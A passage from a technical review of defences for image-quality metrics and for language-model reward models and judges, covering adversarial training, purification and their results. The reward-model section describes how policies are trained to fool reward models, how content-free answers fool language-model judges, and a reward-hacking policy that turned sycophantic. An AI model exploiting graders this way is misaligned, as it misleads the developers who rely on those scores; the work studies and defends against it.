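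The comparison also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage. The adversarially trained LinearityIQA has a correlation of 0.855 on clean images, whereas Chistyakova and colleagues reached about 0.92 on the same dataset with clean images in every batch and a one-step attack. For KonCept512, the figures are 0.815 and 0.913. A better-tuned version would probably have kept more accuracy, perhaps with less robustness. The paper also reports two different results for adversarial training of LinearityIQA against one-step PGD, a gain of 0.365 in one table and a loss of 0.209 in another, so the ranking of the methods against that attack is uncertain.

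The block also slows down scoring every time the metric is used. Before pruning, LinearityIQA took 2.8 times as long to score the test images with the block. Neither training method adds a comparable delay, but an epoch of training with the block took about as long as one of adversarial training and less time than one with the gradient penalty.

### Robust full-reference metrics

Full-reference metrics also need protection, because an attacker can alter the image that the metric compares with the original. LPIPS is a popular target because anyone can download its weights. Each of its training examples contains a reference image, two distorted versions, and a record of which version people found closer to the reference. R-LPIPS uses the same network, trained with an attack on one of the three images in each example. Chistyakova and colleagues attack both distorted versions at once, which gives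 the metric harder examples.

The table compares the results under ten-step PGD. The first three number columns show rank correlation with human ratings on KADID-10k. The last two show how often the metric agrees with people about which of two images is closer to the reference, where random guessing would give 0.5.

| Version | SROCC, clean | SROCC, 2/255 | SROCC, 10/255 | Agreement, clean | Agreement, 2/255 |
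|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.887 | 0.625 | 0.169 | 0.738 | 0.171 |
| R-LPIPS | 0.869 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.279 |
| Both images attacked, limit 2/255 | 0.865 | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.729 | 0.307 |
| Both images attacked, limit 10/255 | 0.847 | 0.823 | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.326 |

On KADID-10k, adversarial training raises the correlation under the strongest attack from 0.17 to 0.77 and lowers it by 0.04 on clean images. Larger limits during training also helped here, unlike with LinearityIQA, so the 2/255 limit favored in the benchmark should not be treated as a rule for every metric.

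All four versions do much worse on the direct comparisons. Even at 2/255, their accuracy falls well below chance, so the attacker can usually make the metric choose the wrong image. The results of the two tests probably differ because KADID-10k includes distortions from barely visible to severe. A moderate shift in scores seldom reorders images that differ so much in quality, but it can easily reverse a choice between two similar ones. Benchmarks of competing encoders often involve comparisons between similar images.

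LipSim takes a stricter approach than R-LPIPS by building its feature network from layers that cannot increase the l2 distance between two inputs, so the whole network cannot either. If a metric of this type scores two images by the distance between their features, an attacker who changes one image by an l2 distance of 0.5 moves its features, and therefore the score, by at most 0.5. This bound holds for every image and every attack of that size, and it doesn't require noisy copies or a straight-line approximation.

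The same limit applies to ordinary distortions. A compression artefact that changes an image by an l2 distance of 6 can add at most 6 to the score, however ugly it looks, while a harmless change in brightness may have an l2 distance many times larger. An attack that changes every value of a 512 by 384 image by 2/255 also has an l2 distance of about 6, so a metric that is guaranteed to respond weakly to that attack cannot respond strongly to the artefact.

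## Adversarial training of reward models and language-model judges

Adversarial training uses the same min–max objective for reward models and language-model judges as for image-quality metrics, but developers have to find the adversarial examples differently because a text attack has to produce actual words. They train a language model to write misleading answers, search for edits that raise the score, or produce bad answers by a simple rule. They also need evidence that these answers are bad, because nobody has rated them. That evidence often comes from another grader, which may make the same mistakes.

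### Training a policy to fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy, a language model that writes answers that a target reward model (R₁) overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, starts from an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An answer that R₁ scores highly may deserve its score, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model, R₂, as evidence of quality. It standardizes both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

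The simplest approach would be to search for answers on which the two models disagree most, but they may only disagree about how good a good answer is. Suppose answer A scores 4 under R₁ and 1 under R₂, while answer B scores 0.5 and −2. The disagreement is larger for A, although both models rate A above average. Bukharin and colleagues instead give the policy the reward

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x),

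where x is the prompt, y the answer, and T(x) the average score that R₁ gives the original chat model's answers to that prompt. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, answer A earns −6 and answer B earns 20.5. An answer below the threshold earns a much lower reward that still rises with R₁, so the policy first learns to satisfy the target.

In a synthetic experiment that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, the full method succeeded in 93% of attempts. Giving both models equal weight reduced the success rate to 16%. Without the threshold, no attack succeeded, presumably because the policy wrote answers that both models rated poorly.

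The researchers then keep only those of the policy's answers for which R₁ is above the threshold and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. If the values follow a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of ordinary answers would pass the second test. The strict cut-off matters because a small difference between the two models' scores is a weak indicator of quality. For ordinary answers, the correlation between this difference and the larger model's score was −0.05, compared with −0.70 for the adversarial policy's answers.

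Bukharin and colleagues pair each remaining answer, as the rejected response, with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that R₁ scores above average. Nobody has to label these pairs. They add about 1,000 of them to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, and then attack the new model. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the final chat model worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers are too similar to each other.

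With two rounds of adversarial training, a developer must train three reward models and two adversarial policies to get a final chat model. Bukharin and colleagues needed 672 GPU hours for this, three times as many as for ordinary training.

### What Adv-RM achieved

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the highest-scoring reward models on the RewardBench benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and a judge preferred the ordinary one. The judges were two language models and four human annotators. The annotators rated 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced an answer.

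| Target reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The overrated answers included repetitive, partly nonsensical and badly punctuated text, and each reward model had a different weakness. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others, so a developer probably cannot reuse pairs collected against someone else's model. Llama 405B missed most of the successful attacks on Llama-Nemotron. The test counts its preference only if it chooses the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped, so inconsistent choices may explain some of the misses, but Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fool the judges.

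They then trained chat models against the adversarially trained reward model. Quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic experiment, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main gain was stability. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The chat-model experiment is a useful test of transfer, because training pushes a chat model towards any answer with a high reward, with no second reward model to guide it towards bad ones. The direct test of robustness is narrower, since it repeats the Adv-RM attack. People rated only the attacks. To evaluate the chat models' answers, the researchers relied on the two language-model judges and on Llama-Nemotron 70B, which their own attack had fooled in 83% of cases.

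### Consistency under rewording

Another method trains the reward model to give similar scores to different wordings of the same answer. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, began by measuring how sensitive reward models are to wording. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer is known to be better, and applied 28 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typing errors and added code comments. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always states its result in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that it had partly been scoring the format.

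To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each training answer y as ỹ and minimised the average of

(f(x, y) − s)² + α(f(x, y) − f(x, ỹ))²,

where f is the reward model's score, s the human rating and α = 10. They compared this with data augmentation, which simply gives the paraphrase the same rating as the original. Suppose people rate an answer at 4, and the model gives 4 to the original and 3 to the paraphrase. Augmentation counts an error of 1, while the consistency loss counts 10. If the model gives 3 to both, augmentation counts 2 and the consistency loss only 1. Training for consistency therefore prefers two equally wrong scores to one right score and one wrong one, which may explain why it lowers accuracy on the original pairs.

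The table compares ordinary training with consistency training on the four parts of the benchmark.

| Subset | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, changed pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

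The model improved less than the halved drop suggests. For chat, 3.1 points of the 7.4-point reduction come from lower accuracy on the original pairs and only 4.3 from higher accuracy on the changed ones. For safety, accuracy fell on both sets, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs. Wu and colleagues consider the changed pairs a better guide to real quality, since reward models may have overfitted the original benchmark.

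The benefit extended to changes the model had not seen in training. In the reasoning subset, the drop from changes other than paraphrases fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, although the drop from paraphrases grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. But the researchers designed these changes by hand without optimising them against any model, and they expected targeted attacks to do more damage.

Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the consistent model's choices in up to 59% of cases. It had also written the training paraphrases, and no people rated the answers. Later work has used *reWordBench* to test other training methods, including the one in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

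### Attacks that search for a higher score

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether each kind of training also protects against other attacks. Three of the attacks edited the worse of two answers until it scored above the better one. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's gradients to choose replacements, and plausible swaps use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. The fourth attack added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the score rose.

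Most of the training methods use a one-sided penalty. If x is the original text and x′ its manipulated version, the penalty in its simplest form is

max(0, f(x′) − f(x))².

It applies only when manipulation raises the score. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how much worse the manipulated text is, which avoids the labelling problem that Chistyakova and colleagues faced with attacked images. The consistency loss also penalises manipulation that lowers the score. The table gives attack success rates on reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B.

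| Trained on | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Added sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combination without paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

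Training on either simple edits or gradient-guided swaps gave some protection against the other. Paraphrase training worked fairly well on *reWordBench* but hardly helped against these attacks, probably because they search for whatever the reward model overrates, while the changes in *reWordBench* are the same for every model.

Even the combination, which also includes small perturbations of the model's internal word representations, failed against 97% of the plausible swaps. It did raise the average number of search steps from 49 to 83. Each step scores up to 256 candidates, so the attacker has to score roughly 21,000 texts instead of 12,000. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps because they found that a lower limit makes models look more robust than they are. The test assumes that edits never turn the worse answer into the better one. This is safe for typing errors, but a long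 series of plausible word swaps might occasionally correct a mistake.

Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs barely changed, from 63.3% without adversarial training to 62.9% with the combination. Tamber and colleagues also trained chat models using larger versions of the two reward models. In 46.5% of comparisons, a judge preferred the chat model whose reward model had been adversarially trained, and in 42.5% it preferred the other. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original chat model, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The differences are statistically significant but small, and only Gemini 3 Flash confirmed them.

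Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also look for protection that carries over to new attacks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, they train a "Hacker" policy against a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" that learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Attacks also transferred between domains. For example, a Hacker trained to exploit the scoring of code became more sycophantic without being directly rewarded for flattery.

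*HARVE* (2026) changes the reward model without retraining it. It edits the weights w of the last layer, which calculates the score w · h from an answer's features h. The method compares matched pairs of good and exploitative answers to find directions in which their features differ, and then removes the part of w that lies along those directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the new weights are

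w′ = w − (w · v)v.

If the weights are w = (3, 4) and the direction removed is v = (0, 1), the new weights are (3, 0). A trick that raises the second feature by 2 would have added 8 points under the old weights and adds none under the new ones. The score also stops reflecting any real difference in quality along that direction. In tests on eight reward models, *HARVE* was more effective than fine-tuning and preserved general ability. Its benchmark contains 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. The directions come from examples of known patterns, so an exploit that depends on other features could still work.

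### Training judges on content-free answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in language-model judges by accident when a training run collapsed. The run used a judge to compare a policy's answers with reference solutions. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained any solution, but the judge kept approving them. Further tests showed that many judges sometimes accept answers with no content, even when given the correct solution.

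To train a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had labelled correct or incorrect. They added 20,000 new answers cut off after the first sentence, which typically introduces a solution without giving one, and labelled them all incorrect. The table compares three versions of the same 7B model with the larger model that supplied the labels. The false-positive rates are for ten content-free answers across five sets of questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with people beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last two columns give accuracy on two public sets of ordinary answers.

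| Judge | False positives, average | False positives, worst case | Kappa with people | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Trained on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Trained with the 20,000 added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, source of the labels | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 | 94.3% | 78.3% |

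Ordinary judge training accounts for most of the fall in the average rate. The added answers mainly reduced the worst-case rate, which is what matters when a policy searches for the judge's weakest point. They hardly affected accuracy on ordinary answers.

The gain extends beyond the exact training examples, since none of the ten test answers appeared in the training data and some, such as bare symbols or single words in other languages, looked quite different from it. However, all ten are short and have no substantive content, and Zhao and colleagues did not try an optimised attack on the trained judge. They leave to future work the case where misleading text comes at the end of a longer answer.

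The evidence on quality is stronger here than for the other methods. An empty answer cannot be correct, so the false-positive rates do not depend on anyone's judgement. For the comparison with people, five of the researchers labelled 500 ordinary answers without help from language models.

Measures that don't require retraining the judge gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, the 72B model's average false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, which judges often need to see to grade the answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five reduced the 72B model's overall false-positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7B model's from 13% to 40%.

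### When one grader labels another's training data

If one grader labels the training data for another, it can pass on its mistakes. Suppose one reward model overrates 100 kinds of bad answer, and a second overrates 40 of the same kinds. An attack like Adv-RM can find and label only the other 60. After training, the first model still overrates the shared 40, but a test judged by the second model would show no remaining errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss answers that every reward model overrates.

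The second model can also underrate an unusual but good answer, and the new pair then trains the target to reject that answer too. In the human evaluation of Adv-RM, up to 17% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron and 21% of those on Nemotron 340B were not clearly worse than the ordinary answer.

However, a judge does not always inherit the weaknesses of the model that labelled its training data. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the content-free answers, but the 7B judge trained on its labels accepted only about 1%. The 160,000 answers it labelled were attempts at real solutions, which the larger model graded fairly reliably, so its weakness probably affected few of the labels. The risk is greater when the training data consists of answers that an attacker has selected to exploit a grader.

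One common response is to use an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the developer averages the scores or reduces the score when the models disagree. Ono and colleagues review studies in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, but the policy could still exploit features that misled every member. Training the members on the same preference data makes shared mistakes more likely. Adding members can reduce random errors, but it does not remove a preference for long answers that is already in the data.

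Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem, because a program can compare the final result with a known solution. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses this approach to test process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. It tracks the average reward and the share of correct final answers during training on competition mathematics. If the reward rises while accuracy does not, the policy is exploiting the reward model. A correct result can still come from faulty reasoning, and this check does not work for essays or advice.

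Developers can also derive labels from how they construct the data, as with the truncated answers in Zhao and colleagues' training set. RRM does this by comparing an answer with random answers to other prompts. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, RRM was a strong competitor to Adv-RM but less stable.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge and a text generator together using only reference samples, labelling each text by its origin. In an experiment with research grant texts, the generator's success at fooling the judge fluctuated during training, and some tasks needed a judge much larger than the generator. Origin is an imperfect substitute for quality, since an excellent generated text still counts as a fake.

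The most direct reply is to have people check a sample of the labels, since they can find errors that graders share. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, compares several judges' ratings with human labels and concludes that the judges do not measure robustness reliably. People confirmed all 50 of the checked attacks on Skywork, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, or about 60 wrong labels among 1,000 pairs. Even so, checking 50 pairs takes little effort compared with 672 GPU hours, and it would catch a labeller that is often wrong.

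People should also check the answers that a policy writes late in training, because the policy may have found a rare mistake and repeated it in every answer, and a random sample is much less likely to catch it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a suitable loop, in which a reward model learns from all human data collected so far and a policy then searches for the biggest exploit of that reward model. If people rate the answers the policy finds, the next reward model can learn from an error that no other grader had noticed. Bukharin and colleagues trace a similar idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues but consider it expensive and difficult to rely on human annotators this way.

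## Cleaning images before they are scored

Purification leaves the metric unchanged, so a developer can put the same cleaning step in front of any metric without the retraining that adversarial training requires. Depending on the method, cleaning takes anywhere from a fraction of a millisecond to seconds. The main risk is that it also removes flaws the metric should measure.

### Restoring the score and the picture

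In the 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues define the ideal cleaned image as the image x″ that minimises

|f(x″) − f(x)| + λρ(x″, x),

where x is the original image, f the metric, ρ a distance between images and λ a weight. The first term is small when the score returns to its old value, and the second when the picture does. A real defence sees only the attacked image, so it has to guess which details belong to the attack.

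Suppose viewers and the metric both rate a photograph with visible compression blocks at 40, and an attack raises the metric's score to 70. An ideal cleaner would return the blocky photograph and bring the score back to 40. A network trained to restore damaged pictures would work very well for a classifier, but here it might also remove the blocks, and the metric might then score the result at 65. That could be a fair score for the restored picture, but the contestant submitted the blocky one.

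### How each kind of cleaning works

A white-box attack on pixels matches each change to the slope of the score at that pixel, so that thousands of tiny effects add up. Mirroring the image moves each change to a pixel where the slope has an unrelated sign, so most of the effects cancel. In the earlier example of a 512 by 384 image, coordinated changes raised the score by about 23 points, while the same changes with random signs typically moved it by 0.03. Rotating the image, or cropping and enlarging it, also misaligns the attack.

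Flipping helps only because metrics respond differently to an image and its mirror image. If a metric always gave both the same score, an attacked image would keep its inflated score after the flip. Tanawongsuwan and Phongsuphap (2026), in *Flip-Robust Neural Image Assessment (FR-NIMA) for Spatially Consistent IQA*, measure this "flip gap" and train metrics to reduce it. A smaller gap makes scores more consistent for honest users, but if the gap also shrank for attacked images, flipping would be a weaker defence.

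JPEG compression converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. Decoding multiplies it by the step size again. With a step size of 20, a coefficient of 3 that an attack has raised to 9 still decodes to 0, which removes the change. But if the attack raises a coefficient from 8 to 14, the original decodes to 0 and the attacked version to 20, so compression enlarges the change from 6 to 20. An attacker who knows the step sizes can choose changes that push coefficients past a rounding threshold. Colour quantization reduces the number of colours in an image and can erase or enlarge small changes in much the same way.

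Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens any pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. Neither removes coarse patterns, because these change neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Adding random noise leaves the attack in the image but changes the surrounding pixel values, so the gradients the attacker relied on may no longer apply.

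DiffPure combines noise with a diffusion model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey, describes it as the standard diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure first mixes the attacked image x′ with Gaussian noise z:

x_t = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z.

The model then removes the noise step by step and fills in the detail the noise covered. With α = 0.98 and pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, or about 18 of the 255 brightness steps. That is nine times as large as an attack of 2/255, so the model can hardly recover the attack. Film grain and faint compression artefacts may be as small as the attack, and the model replaces them with detail typical of the photographs it was trained on. A lower α hides stronger attacks but also more of the original picture.

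### Why blur is a poor cleaner

Blurring every image lowers every score, which alone would not affect a ranking, but it also makes the images more alike. If an image already has a Gaussian blur of width b, a further Gaussian blur of width s brings the total width to √(b² + s²). Suppose one photograph has a blur of 0.5 pixels and another has three times that, 1.5 pixels. After a cleaning blur of 2 pixels, their blurs are 2.06 and 2.5 pixels wide, so the second is only about a fifth blurrier.

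Cleaning can also look more effective than it is, because the error it introduces can offset the attack's. In their purification study, Gushchin and colleagues applied ten attacks to images scored by LinearityIQA and measured how far each cleaned image's score was from the score of the unattacked, uncleaned original. Gaussian blur moved the scores of unattacked images by 24% on average, but those of images attacked with FGSM and its variants by only 11%, probably because the two errors partly cancelled. If an image scores 60, blur alone might lower its score to 46. If the attack still adds eight points after the blur, the result is 54, which looks like a fairly successful defence. A stronger attack could bring the blurred image's score back to 60 or above.

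DiffPure also blurs images, and in the same study it moved the scores of unattacked ones by 15%. Gushchin and colleagues tried two repairs, of which unsharp masking worked better. This filter strengthens edges by subtracting a blurred copy from the image and adding the difference back. It reduced the shift on unattacked images to 11%, and the average shift over unattacked and attacked images from 9.3% to 8.2%. However, it cannot recover lost detail, and it also sharpens photographs that were blurry to begin with.

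Sharpening makes sense only after DiffPure has removed most of an attack, because it amplifies any fine pattern, including the attack. In the 2024 benchmark, attacks still shifted scores by an average of 56% of the metric's range when unsharp masking was the only defence, compared with 60% without any defence.

The other repair copied the edge pixels of the attacked image back into the cleaned one. This brought the cleaned image closer to the original, as measured by PSNR, but doubled the average score shift to 19.5%. Gushchin and colleagues suggest that LinearityIQA is particularly sensitive to edges, in which case the repair also restored the most effective part of the attack.

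The study's main table gives JPEG and resizing identical values in every column except speed. This is probably a copying error, so the study's results for these two methods are unreliable. In a separate comparison, viewers preferred the visual quality of images cleaned by DiffPure and its variants or by two restoration networks, Real-ESRGAN and MPRNet, but this doesn't prove that these methods clean images well.

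### Clean accuracy and running time

The 2024 benchmark measured how much purification reduces a metric's agreement with human ratings on unattacked images. The table shows ten of its 17 methods, with results averaged over seven metrics. Clean SROCC is the rank correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings on unattacked images after cleaning. The last two columns give the score shift as a percentage of the metric's range, first for an attacker who does not know about the defence and then for one who does. DISCO is a network trained to rebuild each pixel from its surroundings.

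| Method (2024) | Clean SROCC | Time per image | Shift, attacker unaware | Shift, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.75 | – | 60.3 ± 56.6 | – |
| Flip | 0.77 | 0.01 ms | 9.8 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 57.2 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.73 | 27 ms | 11.9 ± 5.6 | 32.4 ± 19.4 |
| Random noise | 0.71 | 32 ms | 16.8 ± 4.2 | 55.7 ± 38.4 |
| Crop | 0.71 | 0.3 ms | 16.0 ± 6.6 | 22.2 ± 2.7 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 0.70 | 5.6 ms | 29.3 ± 15.0 | 37.2 ± 14.9 |
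| DISCO | 0.69 | 72 ms | 8.6 ± 1.8 | 55.3 ± 39.6 |
| Resize | 0.69 | 0.4 ms | 14.1 ± 8.0 | 81.1 ± 50.4 |
| Rotation | 0.67 | 4.8 ms | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 19.2 ± 8.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.57 | 1.5 ms | 18.3 ± 7.2 | 49.2 ± 29.7 |
| DiffPure | 0.57 | 2,627 ms | 17.5 ± 1.8 | 27.6 ± 15.4 |

DiffPure had the lowest clean correlation of all 17 methods, marginally below Gaussian blur. It was also by far the slowest, at 2.6 seconds per image. At that speed, a thousand photographs take about 44 minutes, and a ten-second video clip at 30 frames per second takes 13 minutes. Flipping takes almost no time, and its slightly higher clean correlation is probably due to chance.

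DiffPure's shift of 17.5% seems to come mostly from the cleaning itself. It varied by less than two percentage points across metrics and attacks, whereas the shift without a defence varied by 57 points. If parts of the attacks had survived, stronger attacks should have left larger shifts. Gushchin and colleagues find that DiffPure and DISCO are the two best defences when the shift is measured against cleaned originals, which removes this constant effect. The loss of correlation with human ratings remains, however.

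### When the attacker knows about the cleaning

When the attacker takes the defence into account, the average shift for flipping rises from 9.8% to 88.3%. The attacker only has to mirror the image, run an ordinary attack and mirror it back. Flipping loses no information, so this should work about as well as attacking an undefended metric. The benchmark has no adaptive result for undefended metrics, and their non-adaptive shift is only 60.3%. The two columns may therefore not be directly comparable, perhaps because the adaptive tests used a different mix of attacks or attack strengths. If so, the flipping result is a better baseline for the last column than 60.3%.

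By that baseline, resizing hardly helps, while rotation, cropping, DiffPure and differentiable JPEG still prevent much of the shift. The ranges are too wide to rank these four. For example, those for rotation (19.2 ± 8.9), DiffPure (27.6 ± 15.4) and differentiable JPEG (32.4 ± 19.4) all overlap. A developer who uses a single metric could see results far from these averages.

Gushchin and colleagues attribute the better adaptive results to randomness. If the defence rotates each image by a random angle, the attacker must find one perturbation that works at many angles, and changes that help at one may hurt at another. But JPEG compression is deterministic, as is Real-ESRGAN once trained, so randomness cannot explain the results for those two methods. Random noise also did no better than DISCO. Loss of information may be part of the explanation, because rounding and cropping discard some of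 what the attacker adds.

An attacker can work around randomness by optimising the average score over k random runs of the defence,

(1/k) · Σ f(P_r(x′)),

where P_r is the defence with random draw r. Suppose the gradient from one run consists of a part common to all runs and a random part three times as large. One run gives a poor direction. The random part of an average shrinks with the square root of k, so after 100 runs it is only 0.3 times as large as the common part, and the attacker can follow the gradient quite well. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. The benchmark describes attacks through the gradients of the defence and the metric but mentions no averaging, so its results for rotation and cropping may be too favourable.

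A random defence still helps against an attacker who averages over its draws, since the perturbation has to work across all of them. Averaging also takes the attacker time. At 2.6 seconds per run, 60 attack steps with 20 runs of DiffPure each would take about 52 minutes for one image, not counting the time to compute gradients. A contestant with a few images could spend that long on each, whereas the organiser has to clean every submission.

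Random cleaning also gives the same image a slightly different score each time. An organiser can fix the random draws to make results reproducible, but contestants who know the draws face a fixed transformation and no longer need to average over many draws. The organiser could keep the draws secret until the deadline and publish them afterwards.

### Colour filters

AdvCF, the colour-filter attack from the section on adversarial training, adds no noise that blur or compression could remove. Mirroring does not help either, because the filter changes each colour in the same way wherever it appears. A diffusion model may also leave the colours unchanged, because a photograph with a warm tint looks like many of the photographs it was trained on.

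Gushchin and colleagues built the FCN filter, a network of three convolutional layers, to counter the AdvCF attack. They trained it to recover the original colours of 160 images altered by AdvCF and used another 40 for validation. The filter performed best of the 16 purification methods against AdvCF, leaving a score shift of 4%. Against FGSM and its variants, it left a shift of 57%, the largest of any method.

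The result against AdvCF is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack had little effect on LinearityIQA. The attacked images scored within 4.5% of the originals after rotation, even though rotation cannot undo a change of colour. The training images also came from the same collection as the test images. The 2024 benchmark used 14 attacks, including a different recolouring attack. There, the filter left an average shift of 26.8% (± 21.3), or 87.1% (± 54.7) when the attacker knew about the filter.

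A colour cleaner also cannot determine a photograph's original colours, so it cannot distinguish an attacker's tint from one the photographer liked or one caused by a badly adjusted camera. A tint caused by the camera should lower the score, and a filter that corrects it would hide the flaw. Some recolouring improves a picture, and then the higher score is at least partly deserved.

### Simple and learned compression

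Compression is an attractive defence because it is widely available and needs no training. Shumitskaya and colleagues list *Enhancing NR-IQA Model Robustness through Simple Image Compression Techniques* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) among the purification defences for quality metrics. The 2024 benchmark supports using compression to some extent, since differentiable JPEG lowered the correlation on clean images by only 0.02 and limited the average shift under adaptive attack to 32%.

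Experience with classifiers is a reason for caution about relying on image cleaning. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that Guo and colleagues presented JPEG compression as a very effective defence for classifiers, but Shin and Song later bypassed it entirely by making the compression differentiable. Attackers can handle other steps that have no usable gradient by running the real step to compute the output and using a smooth substitute only to calculate the gradient. A defence that only hides its gradient can therefore look strong in one test but fail when an attack approximates that gradient.

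Newer work replaces JPEG with neural networks that learn to compress images. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) compared two such compressors, HiFiC and ELIC, with JPEG as defences for image classifiers. The learned compressors protected the classifiers better, especially those based on transformers. The researchers also tried compressing and decompressing an image several times. But every defence was vulnerable once the attacker could calculate gradients through the compression.

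*Keep It Real* found that compressors that produce realistic reconstructions kept most of their accuracy even under adaptive attacks, while less realistic ones such as Hyperprior failed. The paper reports that hidden gradients do not explain the difference, and suggests that realistic reconstructions are robust because they stay close to natural images.

This helps classifiers but could be a problem for quality metrics. A compressor that always produces a realistic photograph has to invent texture where the input has none. Given a smeared or blocky image, it may return a convincing one, so it could remove both the attack and the flaws that the metric is supposed to measure. A test on quality metrics would need to include heavily distorted originals to measure how often this happens.

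### Newer diffusion methods

Recent diffusion purifiers try to preserve more of the image. *MANI-Pure* (2025) varies the amount of noise across the image's components instead of adding the same amount everywhere. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, it raised the attacked images' similarity to the clean originals, measured by SSIM, from 0.82 to 0.93, while DiffPure raised it only to 0.83. LPIPS, which measures distance from the originals, fell from 0.39 to 0.21 with DiffPure and to 0.11 with *MANI-Pure*. These tests used classifiers, but images cleaned for a quality metric also have to stay close to the originals.

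*NADD* (2026) instead adds much more noise and changes the reconstruction so that the output still looks good. It reports consistently high-quality images even at its highest noise levels. This is an advantage for a classifier, but a quality metric needs a purifier that returns a bad image when the original was bad, and high average output quality does not show that NADD does this.

Attackers also use diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reviews attacks on classifiers in which the diffusion model makes the image look more natural after every step. A purifier that removes whatever looks unnatural has little to remove from such an image, and the survey lists attacks that remain effective after DiffPure or JPEG compression.

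*BiRQA* (2026) compares purification with adversarial training on an actual quality metric. As with R-LPIPS, the test uses two-image comparisons with human choices. The last two columns are averages calculated from the paper's results for five white-box and two black-box attacks.

| Version of the metric | Clean | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.794 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
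| Random flip | 0.751 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Random rotation | 0.720 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| DiffPure | 0.741 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial training | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

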